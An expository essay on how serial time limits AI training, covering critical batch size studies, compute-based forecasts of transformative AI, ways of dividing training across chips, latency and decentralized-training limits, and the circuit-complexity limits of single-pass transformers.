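B_noise equals B_simple if the loss has the same curvature in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic but found that the two usually differed only by a small constant factor. A training step on B_noise examples makes half the maximum progress, and a step on ten times as many makes 91% of it.

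### The price of fewer steps

For a whole training run, they derived a trade-off between the number of training steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1.

Smin is the fewest steps the network could take to reach a given loss, with unlimited examples per step. Emin is the fewest examples it could use to reach that loss, with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin.

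At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps. The first bracket is then 1, so the second must also be 1, and the run needs twice the minimum number of examples. If a run is to finish in 1.1 times the minimum number of steps, the first bracket is 0.1, so the second must be 10, and the run needs 11 times the minimum number of examples. The second run takes 45% fewer steps than the first but 5.5 times as much computation.

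| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum | Speedup from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 | 1.09 |

The number of examples measures work, and the number of steps measures depth. Unlike the computations in Brent's bounds, where work and depth are fixed and surplus processors sit idle, training always has more examples for surplus processors to work on. They run at full power even though most of what they compute is redundant, and a developer who counts only operations per second wouldn't notice the redundancy.

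McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes that differed enormously between tasks.

| Task | Early in training | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 images | 200 images |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 images | 15,000 images |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 700 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| The video game Dota, one against one | 50,000 frames | 3 million frames |

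McCandlish and colleagues didn't have enough compute for a full measurement on five-a-side Dota, so they estimated a useful batch size of more than 8 million frames. Harder tasks seem to allow more parallelism, presumably because their examples differ more and so each adds new information. The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that of simple Atari games, but the number of training steps increased by a smaller factor. McCandlish and colleagues therefore suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful models might be parallelizable. This is very good news for a forecaster who adds up processors, though the evidence came from a handful of games.

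Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the same question in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data and training algorithm, and counted the steps each needed to reach a target error. Unlike many earlier researchers, they retuned the settings for every batch size. In every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, but the reductions then shrank and eventually stopped.

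The batch size beyond which larger batches stopped helping depended on the network and the training algorithm. Transformers could use larger batches than a recurrent network on the same text, and adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, also made larger batches useful. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches make the finished network worse, and attributed most earlier reports of harm to poor tuning or unequal computing budgets. They also concluded that if more data parallelism stopped helping, engineers might do better to design machines for serial speed.

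### How the critical batch size grows

Experiments on language models have since separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more examples than perfect scaling would require, which is stricter than allowing twice the minimum. By their fitted formulas, making a model ten times larger raises the critical batch size by only 22% if the amount of text stays the same, but about triples it if the text also grows tenfold. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, likewise found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

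Shallue and colleagues had found no consistent effect of data set size. But they varied the number of different examples available, while the later researchers varied how much text the model processed before reaching its target. More text allows a lower loss, and McCandlish and colleagues had already found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls.

The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for D tokens of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used it to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens. Over that range the critical batch size rises from about 390,000 tokens to 4.1 million, so 152 times as much text takes only about 14 times as many steps. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the text. If both grow 152-fold, total computation grows about 23,000-fold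 while the number of sequential training steps grows 14-fold, and the rest of the growth comes from larger matrices and larger batches. This supports the guess that most of the extra compute would be parallelizable, provided that each step doesn't take much longer in the larger model.

However, the formula doesn't hold in every setting. For 10.4 billion tokens, it gives a critical batch size of 1.2 million. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which used a different training method and a looser definition of critical batch size, found almost no loss of quality up to 2 million, the largest batch tested.

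In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They took saved copies of a model from different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size that did as well as the smaller ones. In models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, they trained a model in 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss.

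If the critical batch size stays level after that point, the number of steps added is proportional to the amount of text added, so the chain grows much faster than the formula of Zhang and colleagues implies. Merrill and colleagues said it was unclear whether their curve was compatible with that formula.

They also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. The derivation by McCandlish and colleagues assumes a simple training algorithm that developers of language models rarely use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate. The trade-off formula has been more reliable. Bergsma and colleagues found that it fitted their runs well except at very small batch sizes. The formula predicts that a batch of one example needs the least data,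 but in practice very small batches do worse. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a different formula that allows for this.

The same pattern appears when language models learn by trial and error. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), larger batches reduced the number of training steps over a certain range without requiring more samples, but the runs with the largest batches departed from this trend.

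### Forecasts in total FLOP

While these researchers were separating steps from examples, forecasters adopted a unit that combines them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates the total FLOP for training as

C ≈ 6 × N × B × S,

where N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. A run with a million steps and a run with a thousand steps and batches a thousand times larger have the same C, although the first has a chain a thousand times as long. The scaling laws therefore treat the minimum number of steps as a separate quantity, but most forecasts use only the total.

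OpenAI's "AI and Compute", by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, had popularized this total in 2018. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, they found that the compute for the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since AlexNet, doubling every 3.4 months. The series repeated the analysis with 57 systems and got a doubling time of 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021, but warned that the choice of systems was somewhat arbitrary. "AI and Compute" didn't separate faster hardware from higher spending. But in their paper on batch sizes, Amodei and his colleagues called parallelism both a major enabler of this growth and a limit on it, since a run that parallelizes poorly could take too long to be feasible.

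In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used total FLOP to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system from several "biological anchors". One was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and another was the computation done by evolution. She put most of the weight on estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. The forecast date was when somebody could afford that much compute.

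*Transformative AI and Compute* treats the affordable amount of compute as the product of three factors: the FLOP a dollar buys, the money available for one training run, and an allowance for better algorithms. Cotra expected the FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years and the money available for one run to reach as much as 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that chips would deliver about a third of their nominal computing power. By the delay formula, this assumption delays the forecast date by about four years if hardware prices are the only factor that improves. Because the fraction is fixed, it allows for inefficiency but not for a ceiling.

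The three factors don't include serial time, so comparing the FLOP required with the FLOP affordable implicitly assumes that developers can spread the run over as many chips as they can afford and still finish in an acceptable time.

A rough calculation suggests that at the upper end of Cotra's range, the number of training steps could delay a run that somebody could already afford. According to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Cotra gave about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms. With 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, that much compute would train a model on about 6 × 10^17 tokens. The formula of Zhang and colleagues then gives a critical batch size of 5 billion tokens and between 110 and 140 million steps. At one second per step, training would take about four years. This extrapolates the formula millions of times beyond the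 data behind it, so the four-year figure itself deserves little trust.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the best-known attack on the method, called forecasting AI from biology a "trick that never works". Its objections had little to do with serial time. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI theorist who shared Yudkowsky's doubts, argued that today's algorithms might not match a brain even with a brain-sized network, and that the compute future algorithms need might follow a completely different rule.

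Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that AI progress had come from compute, human research and "serial time/steps". He thought a forecast should ideally include all three, but that compute deserved the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. Kosoy objected that a constant amount of labour still produces new algorithms every year. She doubted that old chatbots could compete with GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, however much compute they had.

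Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used chess to compare progress in algorithms and hardware. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to less than a thousandth of what it was. By that measure hardware mattered more. But algorithms look far more important if the goal is the level of play reached in 2015, because the old programs basically can't reach it with any amount of hardware.

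Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed that each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and that new algorithms help mainly by extending this range. The move from recurrent networks to transformers fits this description well, because Vaswani and colleagues made many more processors useful without making them faster. Xu's account supports Cotra's forecast only if researchers keep finding such algorithms at a steady rate. He admitted that her starting estimate could be as misleading as a 1950 estimate of how many watts AI would need.

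### Fast progress on slow processors

A 300,000-fold increase takes a little over five years at 3.4 months per doubling. If single processors had kept improving at their rate from 2004 to 2011, they would have become about 2.6 times faster over those five years. Price-performance, doubling every 18 months, would have risen only about 11-fold. Most of the growth must have come from buying more chips, using chips better suited to matrix multiplication, and running them for longer. In those years and the few that followed, neural networks learned to recognise photographs, translate, play Go better than any person and write fluent text.

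So rapid progress in AI did not require rapid growth in serial speed. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall because Dennard scaling had ended, and it supports Bostrom's choice of price-performance as the measure to track. Shulman also listed the end of Dennard scaling and the arrival of GPUs among the events that help show how much hardware contributes to AI progress.

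The evidence covers only the methods that succeeded, though, and researchers chose those methods partly because they ran well on the hardware they could buy. Hanson had raised a similar objection to Moravec's examples, which came from fields where people already expected computing power to help. The record also doesn't show how much faster AI would have advanced if serial speed had also kept doubling every 20 months. A method that needed ten billion sequential training steps would have taken more than a century at the transformer's 0.4 seconds per step, so nobody could have found out whether it worked.

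## From 2020: how far training can be spread over more chips

AlexNet's developers needed two graphics cards in 2012. By 2024, Meta was using 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for 72 days to train one language model, Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The model's 405 billion parameters don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to divide the network as well as the batch. They can divide the work in four ways, each of which eventually stops helping.

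### Four ways to divide a training run

With data parallelism, each copy of such a large network takes up a group of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each group must receive about two numbers per parameter to combine the gradients after a training step, however many groups there are. Adding groups leaves each with fewer examples to process but just as much data to exchange, so the exchange eventually takes up most of each group's time. Larger batches allow more groups to be added before this happens, but they are only worth using up to the critical batch size.

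Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across chips. Each chip multiplies its own block, and the chips must then add up their partial results before continuing. This happens several times per layer, so developers often keep tensor parallelism within a server whose eight GPUs have very fast links. Small blocks also leave each chip idle while it fetches data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it needs matrices with roughly 900 numbers on each side to avoid this.

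Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. A single example gets through the network no faster, but the first stage can start on the next part of the batch while the second stage works on the previous one. With p stages and a batch cut into m parts, each stage is idle for this share of the time:

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m).

If a batch is cut into 8 parts, each of eight pipeline stages is idle 47% of the time. With 64 parts, that falls to 10%. But cutting the batch into more parts makes the matrices smaller again, and a network can't have more stages than layers. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, though it needs about twice the memory.

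Expert parallelism works for mixture-of-experts networks. Each layer of such a network contains several alternative sub-networks, the experts, and every token passes through only one or a few of them. The experts can sit on different chips, and the tokens are sent to them. Once every expert has its own chip, this method can't use any more chips. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the batch, so its matrices are small, and some chips have to wait if one expert gets more tokens than the others.

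Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for the total traffic of each method. In the table, N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers, d and f the dimensions of the matrices, and k the number of groups that share the work. The last column applies the formulas to a network of 121 billion parameters (100 layers, each with two 12,288 by 49,152 matrices), using a batch of 4 million tokens and 64 groups.

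| Method | What it divides | Numbers sent per training step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the batch | 2N(k − 1) | 15 trillion |
| Tensor | the matrices in each layer | about 8BL√(dfk) | 630 trillion |
| Pipeline | the sequence of layers | 2Bd(k − 1) | 6 trillion |
| Expert | the experts in each layer | 2Bd(L − 1)(k − 1)/k | 10 trillion |

Tensor parallelism needs by far the most network traffic, but that traffic grows only with the square root of k, so it compares better on very large machines. If network bandwidth were the only constraint, a developer with 10,000 times as many chips should use 100 times as much tensor parallelism and 10 times as much each of data and pipeline parallelism.

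### The largest run that fits into three months

With all of these methods, the network's layers still have to run in order, and so do the training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this constraint to calculate the largest training run that can finish in a given time, however many chips are used.

In their simplified network, each layer needs two matrix multiplications, one after the other. A training step goes through all L layers once to make predictions and once in reverse to calculate the gradient, so it contains 4L multiplications in sequence. If each takes at least time t, even for tiny matrices, a step takes at least 4Lt.

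The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is 20N/B steps, and the run takes at least

T = 4Lt × 20N/B = 80NLt/B.

A run of length T can therefore train at most N = BT/(80Lt) parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter and token, or 120N² in total, so the largest possible run is

C = 120 × (BT / 80Lt)².

They used 9 microseconds for t, because they had measured at least about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, the GPU before the H100, and sending the results to other chips takes a similar time. They also assumed batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a run of three months.

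With these values, the largest network has about 440 trillion parameters and needs 2.2 billion training steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips can't make the run larger, because every step already takes the minimum time. Runs in 2024 were far from this limit, since a typical matrix multiplication on one GPU took 1 to 10 milliseconds, at least a hundred times the minimum for that operation.

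The result depends on the squares of B, T, L and t, so a threefold error in any one of them changes it ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

### When more chips start to lose power

Well before the limit, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find how large a run can get before each chip falls below 80% of what it could achieve on its own. For ordinary networks without experts, this happened at 3 × 10^27 FLOP with Nvidia's V100 from 2017, 3 × 10^28 with the A100 and 2 × 10^28 with the H100.

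The H100 does slightly worse than the older A100 because an H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic but has only twice the network bandwidth. The H100 still finishes any of these runs with fewer chips, but extrapolating from its nominal power becomes too optimistic sooner than with the A100.

Between these sizes and the latency limit, adding chips still helps, but each added chip helps less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the share of nominal power a machine delivers is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. To train a thousand times faster, a developer would need 10,000 to 32,000 times as many chips. If nominal power grows fivefold per year, that takes about six years, instead of the little over four it would take if the share stayed constant. The delay grows with the length of the forecast, and the latency limit sets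 a hard ceiling.

### The distance from current runs

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a real training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation starts to fall at around 10^28 FLOP, 20 times higher, and the latency limit is around 10^31, 20,000 times higher. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest runs have recently grown fivefold per year. At that rate they would reach 10^28 FLOP in slightly less than two years, in 2027, and 10^31 in about six, in 2031. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the 2024 paper, also predicted problems within about three years.

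Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so the largest runs of 2026 may have no reliable public estimate. The capacity of data centers gives some indication of how large those runs could be. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Lee expected a site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs per month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months.

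Epoch AI's list of the largest data centers shows similar growth, from the equivalent of 760,000 H100s at one site in May 2026 to a planned 3.7 million in January 2028. These figures measure capacity, and companies divide a site among many jobs. But they suggest that a company could attempt a 10^28 FLOP training run at a single site around the end of 2027.

That wouldn't necessarily cause the loss of efficiency seen in the simulation, which assumed eight-GPU servers with much slower links between servers. Nvidia was already selling H100 systems with faster links between servers in 2024, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that these could raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. A run of that size would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

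### Faster links and wafer-sized chips

How much would better hardware help? Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeated the simulation with several improvements to the H100.

| Hardware | Size at which utilisation falls below 80% (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 with ordinary links | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Links between all GPUs as fast as within a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
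| Unlimited bandwidth, delays ten times shorter | 9 × 10^31 |

The two improvements work much better together, since removing one bottleneck mostly leaves the other as the limit. After that, even unlimited bandwidth adds less than a factor of two. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers can shorten the delays by more than a factor of ten without a very different technology, because signals would then be only a few times slower than a chip's access to its own memory. A tenfold reduction would raise the latency limit a hundredfold.

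Some companies make chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keeps much of the communication on one piece of silicon. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph didn't model them. In their formula, such chips would help by reducing t, but a network of 440 trillion parameters would still have to be spread over a great many wafers, and each exchange between wafers would add back some of the delay.

### Larger batches and fewer layers

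The ratio of batch size to number of layers matters more than the hardware, because it could change by a much larger factor. The assumed batch of 4 million tokens is small even by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, used batches of 63 million tokens, and GPT-4 is rumoured to have used 60 million. If the batch were 60 million tokens and nothing else changed, the limit would be 225 times higher.

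The assumption of 100 layers is also too low for such a large network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated from published models that the number of layers grows as the 0.27th power of the number of parameters. By that estimate, a network with 440 trillion parameters would have about 790 layers. They kept batch size and the number of layers fixed because they expected the two to grow at a similar rate.

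The table below applies the rule for layers and keeps the delay of 9 microseconds and the three months, but varies the largest useful batch. The first row uses the level at which the critical batch size flattened out in Merrill and colleagues' small models. The last row uses Zhang and colleagues' formula, in which the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of text.

| Largest useful batch | Largest three-month run (FLOP) |
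|---|---|
| 17 million tokens | 9 × 10^30 |
| 60 million tokens | 6 × 10^31 |
| Growing with the text, up to 4.4 billion tokens | 6 × 10^34 |

The first two results are close to the original estimate, but the third is thousands of times higher. It is more than half of the 10^35 FLOP that Cotra gave even odds of being enough for transformative AI. It also relies on the same extreme extrapolation as the four-year estimate for such a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered an even more optimistic case, with a limit of 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A run that large would need more energy than the world uses in a year, so if batches can grow that fast, latency will never matter in practice.

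It is less clear whether networks can do with fewer layers. Halving the number of layers would quadruple the limit if a wider network with the same number of parameters learned equally well. Epoch AI cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained transformers with little loss of performance, but these don't show that a network could learn as much if trained without those layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on the trade-off between width and depth.

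Developers have also been training smaller models on more text than the 20 tokens per parameter assumed here, because small models are cheaper to run. For the same total compute and batch size, this requires more training steps, which brings the limit closer.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI calculated a latency limit with different assumptions. It counted four matrix multiplications per layer instead of two and allowed 13.7 microseconds for each, including communication within a server. The largest network that can be trained in nine months with batches of 60 million tokens then has 700 trillion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

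Communication between servers is slower. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated a delay of about 50 microseconds per multiplication, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Its final range, which allows batches to grow with the cube root of the model's size, was 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. The agreement with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI used their measurement of the A100 and their argument about batch sizes.

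| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Production of AI chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. So ignoring serial time in pre-training, the long initial training on text, probably causes only a small error in forecasts for this decade. The error could become large in the 2030s if developers find the power and the money but no way to use much larger batches.

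Training for a year instead of three months would also raise the limit, by a factor of 16. Training runs have lengthened by about 20% per year since 2010, but Epoch AI doubts that they will exceed a year, because a developer would have to keep using old algorithms while better ones appeared. A run that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one already under way. In an update to its report *The Longest Training Run*, Epoch AI therefore derives the longest worthwhile run from trends in hardware, algorithms and budgets.

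### Training at distant sites

If power is the main constraint, developers may want to use several power grids. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts from spare capacity at 23 gas plants, with data centers near the plants linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run would use data parallelism, so the sites would have to exchange gradients only once per training step.

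Distance limits the size of a training run surprisingly little. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km loop of fibre, and combining the gradients takes two trips, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million training steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could still reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Bandwidth is harder to obtain. A network with 16 trillion parameters would need about 5 seconds per step to exchange gradients through a single fast switch, though companies can install many switches and fibres in parallel. Over ordinary home internet connections, each exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

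Douillard and colleagues proposed DiLoCo as a way around this in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the network for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since their common starting point and use the average like a gradient to update a shared network. Every site continues from the updated version. If the sites exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they communicate a hundredth as much.

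The copies' weights diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, with exchanges every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
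|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as the models grow. Judging by the losses of Charles and colleagues' ordinary runs, the 1.1% in the last row is about the same as the penalty for training with a fifth less compute. They also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo did better than ordinary training on these, as they had predicted, and used less than a hundredth of the communication.

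Part of that advantage seems to come from the periodic extra update itself rather than from distributing the work, because DiLoCo beat ordinary training even with a single copy of the model, which saves no communication. The 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss was about 1.5% higher with eight copies than with one. Epoch AI equates going from one copy to eight with dividing compute by 1.5. It extrapolates, naively by its own description, that using 10,000 copies would be like dividing compute by six.

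DiLoCo does little to shorten the chain of training steps. Each copy still has to take all its steps in order, and every step still has to go through every layer. DiLoCo does tolerate larger batches than ordinary training, which reduces the number of steps and could raise the latency limit. Otherwise it saves bandwidth and waiting time between sites.

Later versions reduced the waiting further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the sites exchange one part of the network at a time and keep training while the data travels. Combined with shortening the numbers to four bits, this cuts the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. But all copies still have to keep pace with each other, so one broken chip can delay every site.

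Chip failures matter more as machines grow, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a way to deal with these failures. Groups of chips train independently, and a central program combines the results it has received without waiting for the rest.

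In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such groups did useful work 88% of the time. The figure for ordinary data parallelism was 58%, even though it could drop broken sections and continue with the rest. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 80% and 40%. A model with 5 billion parameters was trained on a trillion tokens, with failures simulated at the 1.2-million-chip rate. It averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 69.7 for ordinary training with the same failures and 70.1 for ordinary training without failures.

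When the team mixed faster and slower chips and the central program updated the network as soon as any one group reported, a small model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for other groups brought the score back to 37.0, with no loss of computing time.

The team also tested whether chips that become available for part of a run can shorten it. With four times as many chips for half of the work, a run should ideally take 62.5% as long. Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% as long, and ordinary data parallelism took 80%. These results are impressive, but the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the team used thousands of real chips to stand in for millions.

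Volunteers and small companies already train models over the internet in this way. In 2025, their largest runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest commercial runs. Epoch AI thinks the methods could scale much further, and that these groups are more likely to run out of chips than bandwidth.

### Waiting for attempts to finish

The estimates so far are for pre-training, in which the whole text is available from the start. Developers of reasoning models add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This stage has its own serial delay because the model has to write each attempt token by token, and in the simplest version the next training step can't begin until the longest attempt in the batch is finished.

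Suppose an attempt is 30,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens per second. The attempt takes five minutes, so 1,000 training steps take at least three and a half days. More chips can produce more attempts at once, but they don't make the longest one finish sooner unless they also make the model write faster.

Developers can overlap the steps. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, a slightly outdated version of the model generates the attempts while other chips update the current one. Epoch AI reports that the outdated version is often 2 to 5 steps behind. With a lag of five steps, the minimum time in the example falls from three and a half days to about 17 hours. The system needs some extra computation to run the finished attempts through the current version before learning from them.

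This method also suits computers at distant sites. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, trained its model INTELLECT-2 with attempts from more than 800 computers. The computers that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

Total FLOP is a particularly poor guide to how long this stage takes. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as many operations as generating the attempts, but generating them takes more GPU time because the chips spend most of that time fetching data from memory.

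The delay becomes much more serious if the attempts are long tasks that require running programs or experiments. If an attempt takes eight hours, 1,000 steps take at least 11 months, or about 67 days with a lag of five steps. Waiting for attempts would then limit training more than chip latency does, and at a much smaller scale than 10^31 FLOP. A developer can try to use fewer steps by collecting more attempts per step, but in the 2026 experiments on batch size this worked only over a certain range. Cutting off slow attempts would also save time, but the model would then learn least from the tasks that take longest.

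## From 2022: what a fixed number of steps cannot compute

A transformer's layers also have to run in order when it answers a question, so a network with 100 layers produces each token in 100 sequential stages, whether the question is easy or hard. Since 2022, computer scientists have worked out which problems such a network can't solve in one pass, however wide it is.

### Five objects and a long list of swaps

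Suppose five boxes contain five different objects, and someone reads out 1,000 swaps, such as "exchange the contents of boxes 2 and 5". Finding where each object ends up by making the swaps in order takes 1,000 steps. With enough processors, it takes only ten rounds, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, and so do two rearrangements in a row. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so a processor can combine any two rearrangements with a small table. The first round turns the 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, the second reduces those to 250, and the tenth leaves one.

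Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the circuit value problem, which asks whether the last gate in a given circuit of logic gates is on or off. Each gate takes signals from earlier gates. To start on the later half of the gates before the earlier half is finished, a second processor would have to prepare an answer for every combination of signals it might receive. If 100 wires connect the halves, there are 2^100 combinations, or more than 10^30.

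Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or hardware needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. Growth is "polynomial" if it is no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | those a circuit of polynomial size can solve at constant depth, however long the input is | multiplying or sorting numbers |
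| NC | those a polynomial number of processors can solve in a time limited by a power of log n | tracking the swaps |
| P | those one processor can solve in polynomial time | evaluating a circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. For an input of a million symbols, log2 n is only about 20 and its square about 400, so problems in NC gain greatly from parallel compute. TC0 circuits can be even shallower because each gate can take any number of inputs and switches on when enough of those inputs are on.

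The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means any problem in P can be quickly converted into a circuit value problem. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore put all of P in NC. Most theorists believe no such method exists and that P-complete problems are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

Tracking the swaps is in NC but probably not in TC0. In 1986 David Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n. If constant depth were enough for five objects, it would be enough for all of NC1. Constant depth is enough for four objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that a more familiar task, working out a chess position from a list of moves, is just as hard in this sense.

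### What one pass through a transformer can do

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that for an input of n tokens, the numbers inside the network have at most c × log2 n bits, where c is a constant. That is enough to identify any position in the input, but not to encode the whole input in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers could run any program had relied on unlimited precision, which no real chip has.

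The proof replaces each layer with a circuit. A number with c × log2 n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can list every possible input to a function and look up the result, using three levels of gates. Each layer also has to add up information from all n tokens, which a threshold circuit can do at some constant depth a. A transformer with L layers then becomes a circuit of depth

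3 + (9 + 2a)L.

The length of the text doesn't appear in this formula. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. If tracking swaps takes more depth as the list grows, the transformer must fail on lists beyond some length.

The theorem doesn't give that length, which can be very large. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits can't decide whether a sufficiently long text contains an odd number of ones. Yet a single layer was enough for this task in their experiments. The theorems are also about exact answers to every possible input, and a model can be useful without getting every answer exactly right.

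Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that this limit comes from the same design that makes transformers easy to train. That design lets a transformer train on a whole text at once, but it also keeps the computation shallow. They called this the parallelism tradeoff and expected any equally parallel design to have similar limits. They also suggested, without evidence, that the limit might help learning by ruling out some solutions. A recurrent network makes the opposite tradeoff. It can track the five objects with one update per swap, but it is slow to train.

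### Why writing out the steps helps

The TC0 limit applies only to answers that take a single pass. When a model writes a chain of thought, it reads each token back before producing the next, so every token adds another pass through all the layers. The model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each new arrangement depends only on the last one and a single swap.

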